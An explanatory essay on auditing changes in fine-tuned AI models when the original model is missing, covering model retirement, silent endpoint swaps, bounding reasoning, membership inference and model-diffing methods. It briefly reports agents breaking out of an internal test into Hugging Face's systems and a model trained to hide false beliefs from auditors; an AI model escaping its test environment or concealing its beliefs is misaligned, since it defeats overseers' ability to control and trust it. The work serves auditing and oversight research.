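# The no-base-model problem: auditing change in an AI model when the original is unavailable

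## Why auditors often lack the original model

An audit of an AI model is an outside examination of how the model behaves. Many audits try to determine what changed when a company retrained, updated or repackaged a model. The obvious method is to ask both versions the same questions and compare their answers, but often the auditor has only the later model, or only records of past conversations. Vauban's *Access Levels*, a documentation page for an open-source auditing tool, calls this the "no-base-model problem" and describes it as the common case.

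Suppose a company runs a customer-service model that flatters users. The model praises weak business plans and agrees with customers who have their facts wrong. It was made by training a general-purpose assistant further on the company's conversations. The company asks an auditor whether that further training caused the flattery, but gives the auditor only the flattering model.

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves at one point in training. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so it starts from one checkpoint and ends at another. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the existing weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. For a grid of weights W with d rows and d columns, the addition is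 BA, the product of a grid B with r columns and a grid A with r rows, where r is much smaller than d. The fine-tuned model computes with W + BA. If d = 4,096 and r = 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of the full grid's 16.8 million or so.

If a company ships an adapter as a separate file alongside W, the auditor also has the original model, since anyone can leave the adapter off. But if the company adds BA into W and ships only the sum, the auditor cannot recover the original, because the sum alone does not determine W and BA.

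Suppose the auditor sends the model 100 flawed business plans and it praises 40 of them. That figure supports a level claim, which is about how the model behaves now. To support a change claim, that the model behaves differently than it did before, the auditor also needs a figure for the earlier model. If no earlier model survives, logs (stored records of past prompts, replies and actions) can sometimes supply that figure. But the company asked for an attribution claim, that a particular modification caused the difference. To support that, the auditor needs to establish that there is a difference and then rule out whatever else changed around the same time, such as a new system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation).

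The flattery may also predate the fine-tuning. When OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o from developers, VentureBeat reported a critic's argument that OpenAI's training on human ratings had made GPT-4o especially prone to sycophancy. This is one person's opinion rather than a measured result, but if it is right, a company could fine-tune GPT-4o on service transcripts that contain no flattery and still get a model that flatters users because of OpenAI's earlier training.

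### Which model counts as the original

The term "base model" has more than one meaning, so it does not identify which earlier model an auditor lacks. Researchers often use it for the pretrained model, which has been trained on large amounts of text but not yet as an assistant. Developers often use it for whatever model a customer starts from. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models the company is withdrawing, applies the term both to babbage-002 and davinci-002, which are pretrained models that continue a text, and to versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a finished chat assistant. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) uses it in the developers' sense, for the models that were then fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface in its experiments. Vauban's documentation uses it sometimes for the model before any transformation and sometimes for the model before reinforcement learning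 from human feedback (RLHF), the training on human ratings mentioned above.

Some invented figures show how much hangs on the choice. Say the pretrained model praises 10 of the 100 flawed plans, the general-purpose assistant 38, last month's release of the customer-service model 25, and the current release 40. Against the pretrained model the rise is 30 plans, and it covers everything that anyone did after pretraining, including the work of the assistant's developer. Against the assistant the rise is 2, which could easily be chance, so the company's fine-tuning taken as a whole added next to nothing. Against last month's release it is 15, and suspicion falls on the latest update. An auditor who writes "flattery rose compared with the base model" could mean any of these. (The first comparison is awkward in any case, because a pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer requests.)

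From here on, "original model" means the model immediately before the change under audit. That is the assistant if the audit covers the company's whole fine-tuning effort, or last month's release if it covers only the latest update.

Developers sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights. An auditor of the merged model needs both originals, because it can inherit capabilities and side effects from each, as Vauban's *What Changes When Models Are Changed?* points out.

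### Weights and the served system

Users always interact with a model's weights as part of a served system, which also includes the system prompt, the settings, and the surrounding software and hardware. These other parts help produce each reply, and any of them can change while the weights stay the same.

xAI's assistant Grok is the clearest public example of a model whose behaviour changed because of its system prompt rather than its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI attributed two of them to rogue employees and one to a bad update. An auditor comparing Grok's old and new weights would not have found the cause.

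Providers also quantize models, which means storing each weight with fewer digits to save money. Vauban warns that a quantized model can predict text as well as the original but refuse different requests, though it reports no experiment to support this.

Settings disappear as well. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 21, 2026 version of the company's programming interface rejects three parameters, including temperature, that control how randomly a model picks its words. Earlier versions still accept them for models before Claude 4.7. An auditor using the newest version may therefore reach the right model but be unable to run it with the settings a customer used in 2025.

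An auditor can lack the original weights, the original served system, or both. If a complaint concerns a company that served published weights under its own prompt on its own machines, downloading those weights gives the auditor at most the original weights, not the system the company served.

### How the original goes missing

Some originals never reach the public at all. In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. No outsider could have bought access to the prototype, before or after the incident. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, responded with a list of what independent investigators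 would need in order to trace such behaviour to its origin in training:

- the ability to run every model involved and to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- automated searches of the training data, to find how often similar incidents occurred during training
- ideally, ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study the effect on behaviour

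That is roughly what it takes to support an attribution claim about a frontier model, and METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Auditors face the same gap on a smaller scale whenever a developer publishes an assistant's weights without the pretrained version.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the actual investigation, which was much narrower. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the primary model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Companies that withhold access usually cite trade secrets and privacy. These concerns have some basis, since even ordinary query access can let a skilled outsider extract training data or train a copy of the model.

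Goyal and colleagues also measured how well extra queries and computing power can substitute for deeper access. Data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, but access was decisive for catching a developer who reports false outputs. These results are useful for negotiating an audit. However, all of the tasks concern a single model as it is now, so the trade-offs do not apply to an auditor who lacks an earlier model.

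Outside evaluators usually have restricted access to the models they test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that they rarely if ever receive training data, model internals, the model's written-out reasoning, or even basic documentation of how the developer trained it. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent evaluators did see the written-out reasoning and had more time, although Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

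Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have "stable" access, meaning they can still use a model after newer versions replace it, partly so that others can repeat the tests. But they think the lowest of their proposed access levels, query access with minimal information, might suit a minor update to an existing model. That seems backwards for anyone auditing the update itself, because an evaluator who can query only the new version can't measure how minor the update was.

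Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, about fourteen months after the date in the model's name, and requests to it now fail. The company had notified developers on September 30, giving them 61 days' notice against a promised minimum of 60. It acknowledges one downside of retiring models: "Researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies."

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down its generally available models, though a preview model may get as little as two weeks. It has scheduled GPT-5 and o3 to shut down on December 11, 2026, and customers' fine-tuned versions of these models will shut down on the same schedule. In the flattery case, this means the auditor can generally query both the fine-tune and its original until the shutdown date, and neither afterward. When OpenAI earlier announced the end of an older GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot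 (one fixed version of the model), it exempted the fine-tuned models that customers had built on it, which left those customers in the auditor's position, with a working fine-tune and no original. Repeating the training will soon be difficult too, because OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers cannot start new jobs on its self-serve platform from January 6, 2027.

Platforms can retire the same model on different dates. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* lists May 1 as the end date for Claude Opus 4 on the data company's service, six weeks before Anthropic's date of June 15. Amazon Bedrock also sets its own schedule for the Claude models it hosts, so it's worth checking every platform before declaring a model unavailable.

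A retired model's weights may still exist. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and from then on of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore still run a before-and-after comparison on Sonnet 4.5, or let an auditor run one. It takes models offline because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number. The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic kept available after the retirement date of January 5, 2026 given in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder reports no similar commitment for future models.

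When an audit concerns one stage of training, the original is an intermediate checkpoint, which the preservation commitment does not mention. Checkpoint files are large, so people limit how many they keep or share. For example, *ReplayAudit* (2026) proposes a way to audit outsourced fine-tuning from sealed records. Its evidence archive includes 1,689 source files but omits 172 large files of checkpoints and training state, listing only their locations and digests. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Readers can use it to confirm that a recovered file is the right one, but not to rebuild the file. They can therefore check the recorded decisions and recompute the summaries, but they cannot rerun every audit. This is a mild case because the omitted files may still be at the listed locations.

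A provider can also replace a model without changing its name, which is harder to notice than any of this. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the scores the model gave to its most likely first tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. They flagged a change only when those scores shifted far beyond the endpoint's usual variation, and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, where a customer might think the name guaranteed which model they were using.

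These changes are only suspected, because the researchers had no independent record of what the providers did, and their method cannot tell new weights from new software or hardware. When they asked some of the providers, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method detected no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

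Some model names are designed to point to another model. For example, OpenAI's list of withdrawn models describes gpt-4-turbo-preview as pointing to the dated snapshot gpt-4-0125-preview. A provider can redirect such a name to a different model, so a log that records only that name may not identify the model that replied.

Finally, the auditor may not know which model the original was. *JUMP* (2026) presents a method of membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. Its main version assumes that the model's lineage is known, either because the model is a disclosed fine-tune of a published checkpoint or because its owner has kept both models. A second version is for cases where the earlier checkpoint is unavailable. The evidence for this reason is weaker than for retirement, because it comes from an assumption in a research method. A documented dispute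 over which model a particular model was derived from would be stronger evidence.

Vauban, which grades its claims by the access behind them, calls a missing original "the common case" but gives no count to support this, and some researchers assume the original is available. *Refinement Provenance Inference* (2026) tests whether a developer had a language model rewrite the prompts in a fine-tune's training data. It assumes access to the underlying model because developers often release fine-tuned models alongside a base checkpoint or explicitly link them to one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a method for finding a fine-tuning task that someone has poisoned with biased content, assumes in its main setting that the auditor can query both models. Neither paper gives a count. Each view is probably right for some auditors, since a person who downloads a published fine-tune can often download its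 parent too, while a person who rents a closed model gets whatever version the provider is serving that day.

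## What one model cannot show about change

To measure how often the customer-service model agrees with customers who have their facts wrong, the auditor writes a fixed set of prompts, each containing a customer's mistake. The changed model agrees with the mistake 18% of the time. If this rate is p1 and the original model's rate on the same prompts and settings is p0, the change is p1 − p0. The auditor can't calculate it because they have only p1.

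### Putting bounds on the change

A rate must be between 0% and 100%. An auditor who knows nothing about p0 can therefore say only that the change is between −82 percentage points, if the original went along with every mistake, and +18, if it went along with none. This interval is 100 points wide whatever the value of p1, and it always includes zero because the original might have gone along with mistakes just as often as the changed model.

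Records of the original narrow the interval. If old test reports place p0 between 5% and 12%, the change lies between +6 and +13 points. The auditor still can't give its exact size, but can say that the model got worse. (If the records come from real customers instead of the fixed prompts, the customers may have changed as well. A difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change seen in a group that kept the old model, can sometimes correct for this.)

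The economist Charles Manski developed this style of reasoning under the name partial identification, and set it out in his 2003 book *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. He starts with what can be concluded from the data alone, then adds assumptions and reports how far each one narrows the answer. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. For example, an auditor might assume that training on service transcripts can't have made the model less agreeable. That rules out any p0 above 18% and cuts the interval to between 0 and +18 points, but the auditor has learned nothing new about the original. An auditor who takes p0 from a similar model gets a single number instead of an interval, but must assume that the similar model behaves like the original or that a correction can make up the difference.

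So far, 18% has been treated as the model's true rate. If the auditor estimated it from 100 replies, the 95% confidence interval for p1 is about 12% to 27%. With p0 between 5% and 12%, the change is then between roughly zero and +22 points, so the rise is no longer certain. With 1,000 replies and the same observed rate, p1 is between about 16% and 20%, and the change is between about +4 and +15 points. More replies would narrow the interval for the change further, but never below 7 points, because the range for p0 is itself 7 points wide.

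### When several steps separate the two models

Now suppose the auditor has both models and finds that the original went along with 4% of mistakes and the changed model with 18%. This establishes that the rate rose by 14 percentage points. But the company changed the model in two steps, training it first on service transcripts (step A) and then on customers' satisfaction ratings (step B). Suppose step A alone would have produced a rate of 10%, and step B alone a rate of 5%.

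If A comes first, it adds 6 points and B adds the other 8. If B comes first, it adds 1 point and A adds 13. A's contribution is therefore 6 or 13 points depending on the order in which the steps are counted, because 7 of the 14 points appear only when the model has been through both steps. Testing the model only before and after both steps can't reveal this, since the scores would be 4% and 18% however much each step contributed.

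A checkpoint saved between the steps would have a rate of 10%, so the auditor could report that, in the order the company trained, A added 6 points and then B added 8. The company may care more about whether skipping A would have prevented the problem. No model with B alone ever existed, so someone would have to train the original on the satisfaction ratings only. That model would have a rate of 5%, so skipping A would have avoided 13 of the 14 points. Both answers are correct, so an auditor who attributes the change to a step has to specify whether they mean what the step added or what skipping it would have prevented.

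We can get a single figure for each by averaging over the possible orders, a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. It gives A 9.5 points and B 4.5. This may divide blame fairly, but neither figure describes what happened in any training run.

The work grows quickly with the number of steps. If each of five steps can be included or left out, there are 32 possible models. A developer that saved every checkpoint has six of them, counting the original and the final model, and would have to train the other 26. Training also involves some randomness, so a careful developer would repeat each run. In practice it makes sense to test only the one or two steps under suspicion, by retraining without them.

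The effect of a real training step can depend on the steps before it. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the word "wait" appears in the output of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. Researchers often take the word as a sign that a model is reconsidering its reasoning, and often attribute it to reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining. The rate rose to 4.03 after mid-training, a stage on selected data that included worked-out reasoning, and to 12.68 after RL.

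RL therefore more than doubled the word's frequency in a model that already used it. But in 17 of 18 RL runs on models that lacked the word, its rate stayed below 0.05, even though mathematics scores rose by a median of 42.9 points across the 18. This comparison is less clean than the A-and-B example because the runs used different models and RL recipes, and one other recipe did not multiply the word's frequency even in a model that had it. A cleaner test would apply OLMo-3's RL recipe to the checkpoint from before mid-training. That test may not be useful, because the early checkpoint solved only 0.1% of the problems, which leaves RL almost no correct answers to reward.

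### Two baselines that misled researchers

The "wait" study followed a dispute about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made in 2025 by applying RL directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero often stopped to re-examine its work. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's claim that reflection and similar behaviours "emerge as a result of the model's interaction with the reinforcement learning environment". This claim attributes the behaviours to RL, so supporting it requires measuring the model before RL.

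Earlier sceptics had found self-reflection in the pretrained models that outside researchers used to imitate R1-Zero, but they had not tested DeepSeek-V3-Base itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did so in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, running the 685-billion-parameter model on their own machines and giving it 500 mathematics questions. It already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero did this more often. Self-reflection did increase, then, but RL did not create it. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* likewise reports reflection during pretraining, and argues that attributing such an ability to one phase requires testing the model throughout its training.

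The original model's rate of self-reflection is less certain. Liu and colleagues counted a question if at least one of eight replies contained self-reflection according to both a keyword list and another language model, GPT-4o-mini. They left "wait" off the keyword list because it produced too many false detections. Kou and colleagues later found that labels from language-model judges can show the opposite trends in this kind of behaviour to labels from humans. I would not put much weight on the exact rates, but a few genuine examples are enough to refute a claim that the behaviour was absent, and Liu and colleagues print several.

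R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, which many people read as a sign of developing thought. Liu and colleagues trace part of this growth to the RL algorithm, which divides each answer's training signal by the answer's length, so a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one. When they removed this division and a second adjustment in their own experiments, wrong answers became much shorter. Attributing a change to RL as a whole can therefore be too imprecise.

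In the second case, researchers had the original model but measured it badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that reported better reasoning after RL. One reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even when trained with random rewards. With correct rewards, it gained 28.8 points. Chandak and colleagues compared the papers' starting scores with those in Qwen's own releases and in standardised evaluations, and found that most of the papers' scores were far too low. In quite a few cases, the model scored lower after RL than the original model did when tested properly.

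For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used a starting score of 51.0%. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, got 64.3% for the same model. Much of such a gap can come from the template, the fixed wording that a tester puts around each question. Liu and colleagues tried several on the untrained model, and after their own RL training the model scored 80.0%:

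| Prompt for the untrained model | Untrained score | Apparent gain from RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 template | 0.0% | 80.0 points |
| Qwen's mathematics template | 50.6% | 29.4 points |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% | 18.4 points |
| The question alone | 69.0% | 11.0 points |

A company that serves the model with Qwen's template could truthfully report an improvement of 29.4 points to its users. It could not say that RL had taught the model that much mathematics, because deleting the template gains 18.4 points without any training. In their own paper, Wang and colleagues similarly report that training on a single problem raised the model's score from 51.0% to 79.4%, but putting one worked example in the untrained model's prompt raised it to 75.4%. They acknowledge that for some training problems the improvement may come mainly from fixing the format of the answers.

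Chandak and colleagues compare scores from one evaluation with scores from another, so a better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too, leaving the gains intact. Checking this requires running the original and trained models under the same conditions, which is one reason they asked that future papers publish their trained weights and individual answers. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, an 11-point gain remains even when the starting model gets its best template, which suggests that RL can add something real. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found clearer gains when RL started from pretrained models such as Qwen2.5-Math, and little or no significant gain when it started from models that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's output.

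Smaller mismatches matter too. AIME 2024, another mathematics test, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by more than 3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw a model's score on it vary by up to 15 points between runs that differed only in their random seed, and by up to 8 when they changed the hardware. Before any training, Wang and colleagues' smaller starting model scored 36.0% on MATH-500 as downloaded and 39.6% after their training software saved it with more digits per weight.

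Even a correct starting score would not have explained why random rewards helped. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains to pretraining. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. They suspect that Qwen had seen the problems before and that RL merely helped it recall the answers. On freshly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds two other possible explanations, the model's general strength and a quirk of the RL algorithm that amplifies the model's existing habits, and leaves the question open. I find the memorisation evidence persuasive for MATH-500, but memorisation does not obviously explain the gains from random rewards that other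 researchers report in models outside the Qwen family.

### Membership inference and false positives

An auditor without the original might instead try to attribute the change by showing that the changed model was trained on particular data. If the company denies using a batch of flattering transcripts, evidence that the model was trained on them would at least show that the suspected step took place.

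Membership inference is a common method for testing whether a model trained on a particular text. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied it with only query access to the models. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes a simple version that uses the model's loss, a number that is low when the model gives the text a high probability. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so a low loss on a transcript suggests that the model trained on it. But some texts are easy to predict anyway, so to judge whether a loss is suspiciously low, the tester needs to know what it would be for a model that never saw the text.

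Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that for large commercial models nobody can find this out. They treat membership inference as a test of the hypothesis that the developer left the text x out of training. The false-positive rate is the probability that the test accuses the developer anyway:

FPR = Pr[the test flags f on x | f is a model trained without x]

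The probability is taken over all the models that such training could have produced. To estimate it, a tester would train many models without x and count how often the test flags them. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could not afford the runs. As with p1 − p0, the tester has measured one model and lacks the one to compare it with.

Testers usually estimate the false-positive rate on other texts that the model can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this estimate is far too low. Suppose a model trained without a text x has a loss on x of 0 half the time and 1 half the time, depending on randomness in training, and a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. A test that flags losses below 0.5 makes no errors on the other texts, so its false-positive rate appears to be zero, but for x it is 50%.

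Defenders of membership inference have proposed several ways to choose better comparison texts. One is to use articles published after the model's training data ends, but these mention newer events, which alone may make them harder for the model to predict. Another is to compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff date. These texts are more alike, but this method can test only a small part of the data, and the developer may have collected its articles long before the official cutoff. A third is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues reply with an imaginary case in which J.K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". The Potter version would still be more predictable to a model that was never trained on the books, because Harry Potter appears so often elsewhere on the web.

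They accept some kinds of evidence that a model was trained on a text. Before anyone collects the text, its owner can add a canary, a string drawn at random from a large set of equally likely strings. If the model never saw the canary, every string in the set has the same chance of having the lowest loss. So if the owner drew the canary from 1,000 candidates and it ranks among the lowest 10, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. This test needs no second model. Watermarks, which are statistical patterns hidden in the wording, work in a similar way. The owner can also get the model to reproduce a long, unpredictable passage, which a model that had never seen it would be very unlikely to do by chance.

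Zhang and colleagues wrote about lawsuits over pretraining data, and part of their argument is weaker for fine-tuning, where the data is often small enough to list and a run with adapters can take little compute. An auditor with the original model, the data and the training recipe could fine-tune fifty copies without the disputed transcripts and count how often the test gives a false positive. This is close to the laboratory setting in which Zhang and colleagues consider membership inference sound. Without the original, the auditor has nothing to start the fifty runs from, though the developer may still be able to do them. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) studies a model owner who wants to rebut a membership claim, and such an owner has both the model and its training data.

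Even an auditor who has the original model should not treat it as a model trained without only the disputed transcripts. The original has had no fine-tuning at all, while the hypothesis concerns a model fine-tuned on everything except those transcripts. If the other training data contained similar conversations, the loss on the disputed ones would fall even without training on them. Comparing the original with the changed model therefore tests the fine-tuning as a whole. Testing a claim about one batch of data requires retraining without that batch.

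The argument also applies to claims about behaviour. An auditor can't learn how often a rule wrongly flags models descended from this original by testing it on unrelated models. For example, an auditor might conclude that a company trained its model to be agreeable if the model goes along with more than 15% of customers' mistakes. The auditor tests this rule on 20 unrelated models that nobody trained to be agreeable, and all 20 score below 15%, so the rule appears to produce no false positives. But if the company's original model already scored 16%, the rule would have flagged it before any fine-tuning.

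Zhang and colleagues require evidence that would convince a judge, but many audits need less. An auditor choosing which 50 of 10,000 transcripts to investigate can use a test with an unknown error rate, as long as a more reliable check follows. Zhang and colleagues accept such tests for picking out passages that a person will then check. Stronger evidence requires the company to prepare before fine-tuning. If it plants canaries in its fine-tuning data, a later auditor can test for them without the original model. A positive result would establish only that the model trained on the data, not that the data made it agree with customers' mistakes.

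## What access to the original model adds

Researchers have tested the same fine-tuned models with and without the originals, so we can measure some of what an auditor loses without them. The most direct comparison is in *JUMP*, the membership-inference method whose main version needs the original model. It works on diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text using the words on both sides, instead of writing from left to right.

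The researchers fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA and Dream, each on 1,000 documents from a single collection, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. They did this separately for six collections. They then used the test to try to distinguish the 1,000 training documents from 1,000 others in the same collection.

To score a document, the tester masks 64 of its tokens, has both models predict them, and compares the probabilities that the two models give to the real tokens. For the token x at position i, the gap is:

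gap(i) = log p_changed(x | unmasked text) − log p_original(x | unmasked text)

Suppose a disputed transcript contains the phrases "thank you for your patience" and "a bakery for ferrets". The changed model gives "patience" a probability of 0.90 and "ferrets" a probability of 0.03. An auditor with only this model might think it had memorised the first phrase and never seen the second. But the original model also gave "patience" 0.90, because the phrase is common, so the gap between the two models' log probabilities is zero. The original gave "ferrets" only 0.02, so fine-tuning raised its probability by half, a gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41. Subtracting the original's log probability isolates the predictability that fine-tuning added.

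*JUMP* masks the tokens expected to be hardest for the original, since these show the largest differences between training documents and other documents. It caps each gap at log 1.5 in either direction, so a few extreme tokens can't determine the result, and then averages the 64 gaps.

The researchers report the AUC, which is the chance that the test scores a random training document higher than a random document from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. With the original model, the AUC averaged over the six collections was 0.902 for LLaDA and 0.942 for Dream. Without it, the average was 0.609 for LLaDA and 0.638 for Dream.

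Part of this drop could come from a change of method, because the version without the original model masks every token once, in 16 groups, and measures how strongly the changed model prefers the real token to the alternatives at the same position. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the same 64 tokens and removed only the subtraction. Although the original model had helped to choose those tokens, the AUC fell to 0.562 for LLaDA and 0.618 for Dream, so most of the method's power comes from the subtraction.

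The loss is more serious for an auditor who needs to avoid false accusations. If the threshold for LLaDA is set so that 1% of outside documents are wrongly flagged, the test finds 47% of the training documents with the original model and only 2% to 3% without it. That is too few to be of much use in checking whether a company trained on a particular batch of transcripts.

Having the original does not help much if fine-tuning barely changed the model. After one pass through 1,000 documents, which took 20 training updates, the AUC with the original was 0.526. After two passes it was 0.732. The headline results come from models trained on each document three or four times, so an auditor of a lighter fine-tune should expect weaker results.

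### Differences in logits

*JUMP* requires the auditor to have the suspected documents. Often the auditor has none and wants to know what the fine-tuning was about. Model diffing compares two models' outputs, internal activations or weights to find how the models differ.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare outputs. Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For a token v after some text x, the difference is:

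Δ(v, x) = logit_changed(v | x) − logit_original(v | x)

The auditor runs both models on ordinary web text unrelated to the suspected change. The recommended settings cover the first 30 positions of 1,000 passages, or 30,000 positions. At each position, the auditor lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token appears across all the lists. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the changed model favours more than the original did.

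One of the test models had been trained on fabricated documents about baking cakes. Its logit for "cake" was higher than the original model's at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions. Its logit for "Applied" was also higher at 20,179 positions, so counting every rise does not separate the two tokens well. The average rise differs more, at 2.94 for "cake" and 0.67 for "Applied", and counting only the 100 largest rises at each position helps to separate them.

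A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. Two of the beliefs were that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. "Kotlin" ranked fifth in the Diff Mining list and "chocolate" eighth, and Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

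However, they already had the list of beliefs when they made these matches. The beliefs cover many subjects, including chemical elements, mathematics and the populations of countries, so a few words could match by chance. An auditor without the list would see "Kotlin" and "chocolate" among words like "for" and "in", and would still have to question the model to find out what it believed about either. The words would still be a useful start, because few auditors would otherwise think to ask about Kotlin.

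The choice of text affects what the auditor finds. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. Mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about probabilities. The method can also produce false leads, which could make an auditor who saw only the rankings suspect a harmless model. When the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the cake model's training data, words related to pornography often rose in the rankings. They suggest that the web text contains such words, or that training on it partly undid the original model's suppression of them.

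Diff Mining needs logits or log-probabilities from both models, but not their weights. Either kind of score works because converting logits to log-probabilities shifts every token's score at a given position by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of the differences unchanged. Many providers return only the few highest scores, and the two models' lists may have few tokens in common. The models must also tokenize text the same way, as a fine-tune and its parent usually do.

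### Differences in activations

An auditor who can run both models on their own machines can also compare activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens. It uses the middle layer and the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. If h(j) is the list of activations at token j, the method computes:

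δ(j) = average over the texts of [h_changed(j) − h_original(j)]

Averaging removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves a constant shift that fine-tuning added everywhere. The auditor can turn this shift into words by feeding it back into the model and recording which tokens the model then predicts. A language-model judge rated 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens as relevant to the training data, depending on the type of fine-tune and the model.

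The auditor can also steer the changed model by adding a multiple of the shift to its activations while it writes, which exaggerates the effects of the fine-tuning. One test model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee". Its training data contained nothing about cats, so reading the data would not have revealed the preference.

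Minder and colleagues tested whether this information helps an auditor. They gave the words and steered replies to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had been trained on. With up to five test prompts of its own, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent gave a detailed and mostly correct account for 30% of the models, and the second did so for 1%.

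Both agents could send every prompt to both models, so the gap between 91% and 39% measures the value of seeing the activation differences, not the value of having the original. It also suggests that being able to prompt the original is not enough for an auditor who doesn't know what to ask about.

These fine-tunes were unusually easy to interpret. Every training example for the cake model was about cakes, so the model could predict its training data better by treating cake-related text as more likely in every context. To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the constant shift with the original model's values. This made the models worse at predicting their training documents but, in two of the three tested, better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting.

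Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the shift. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fabricated ones reduced it substantially. When the two were equal in number, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. Some models also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, so the shift may be weaker partly because those models changed less. Broad training of the kind that turns a pretrained model into an assistant left little or no readable trace.

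Diff Mining works better when the training data is mixed. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on versions of the cake model trained on up to twice as much ordinary text as fabricated text. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every ratio, and an agent given its word list identified the training subject more accurately. The comparison used one small model and one subject, so it doesn't establish how well either method would work on a commercial update made for many purposes.

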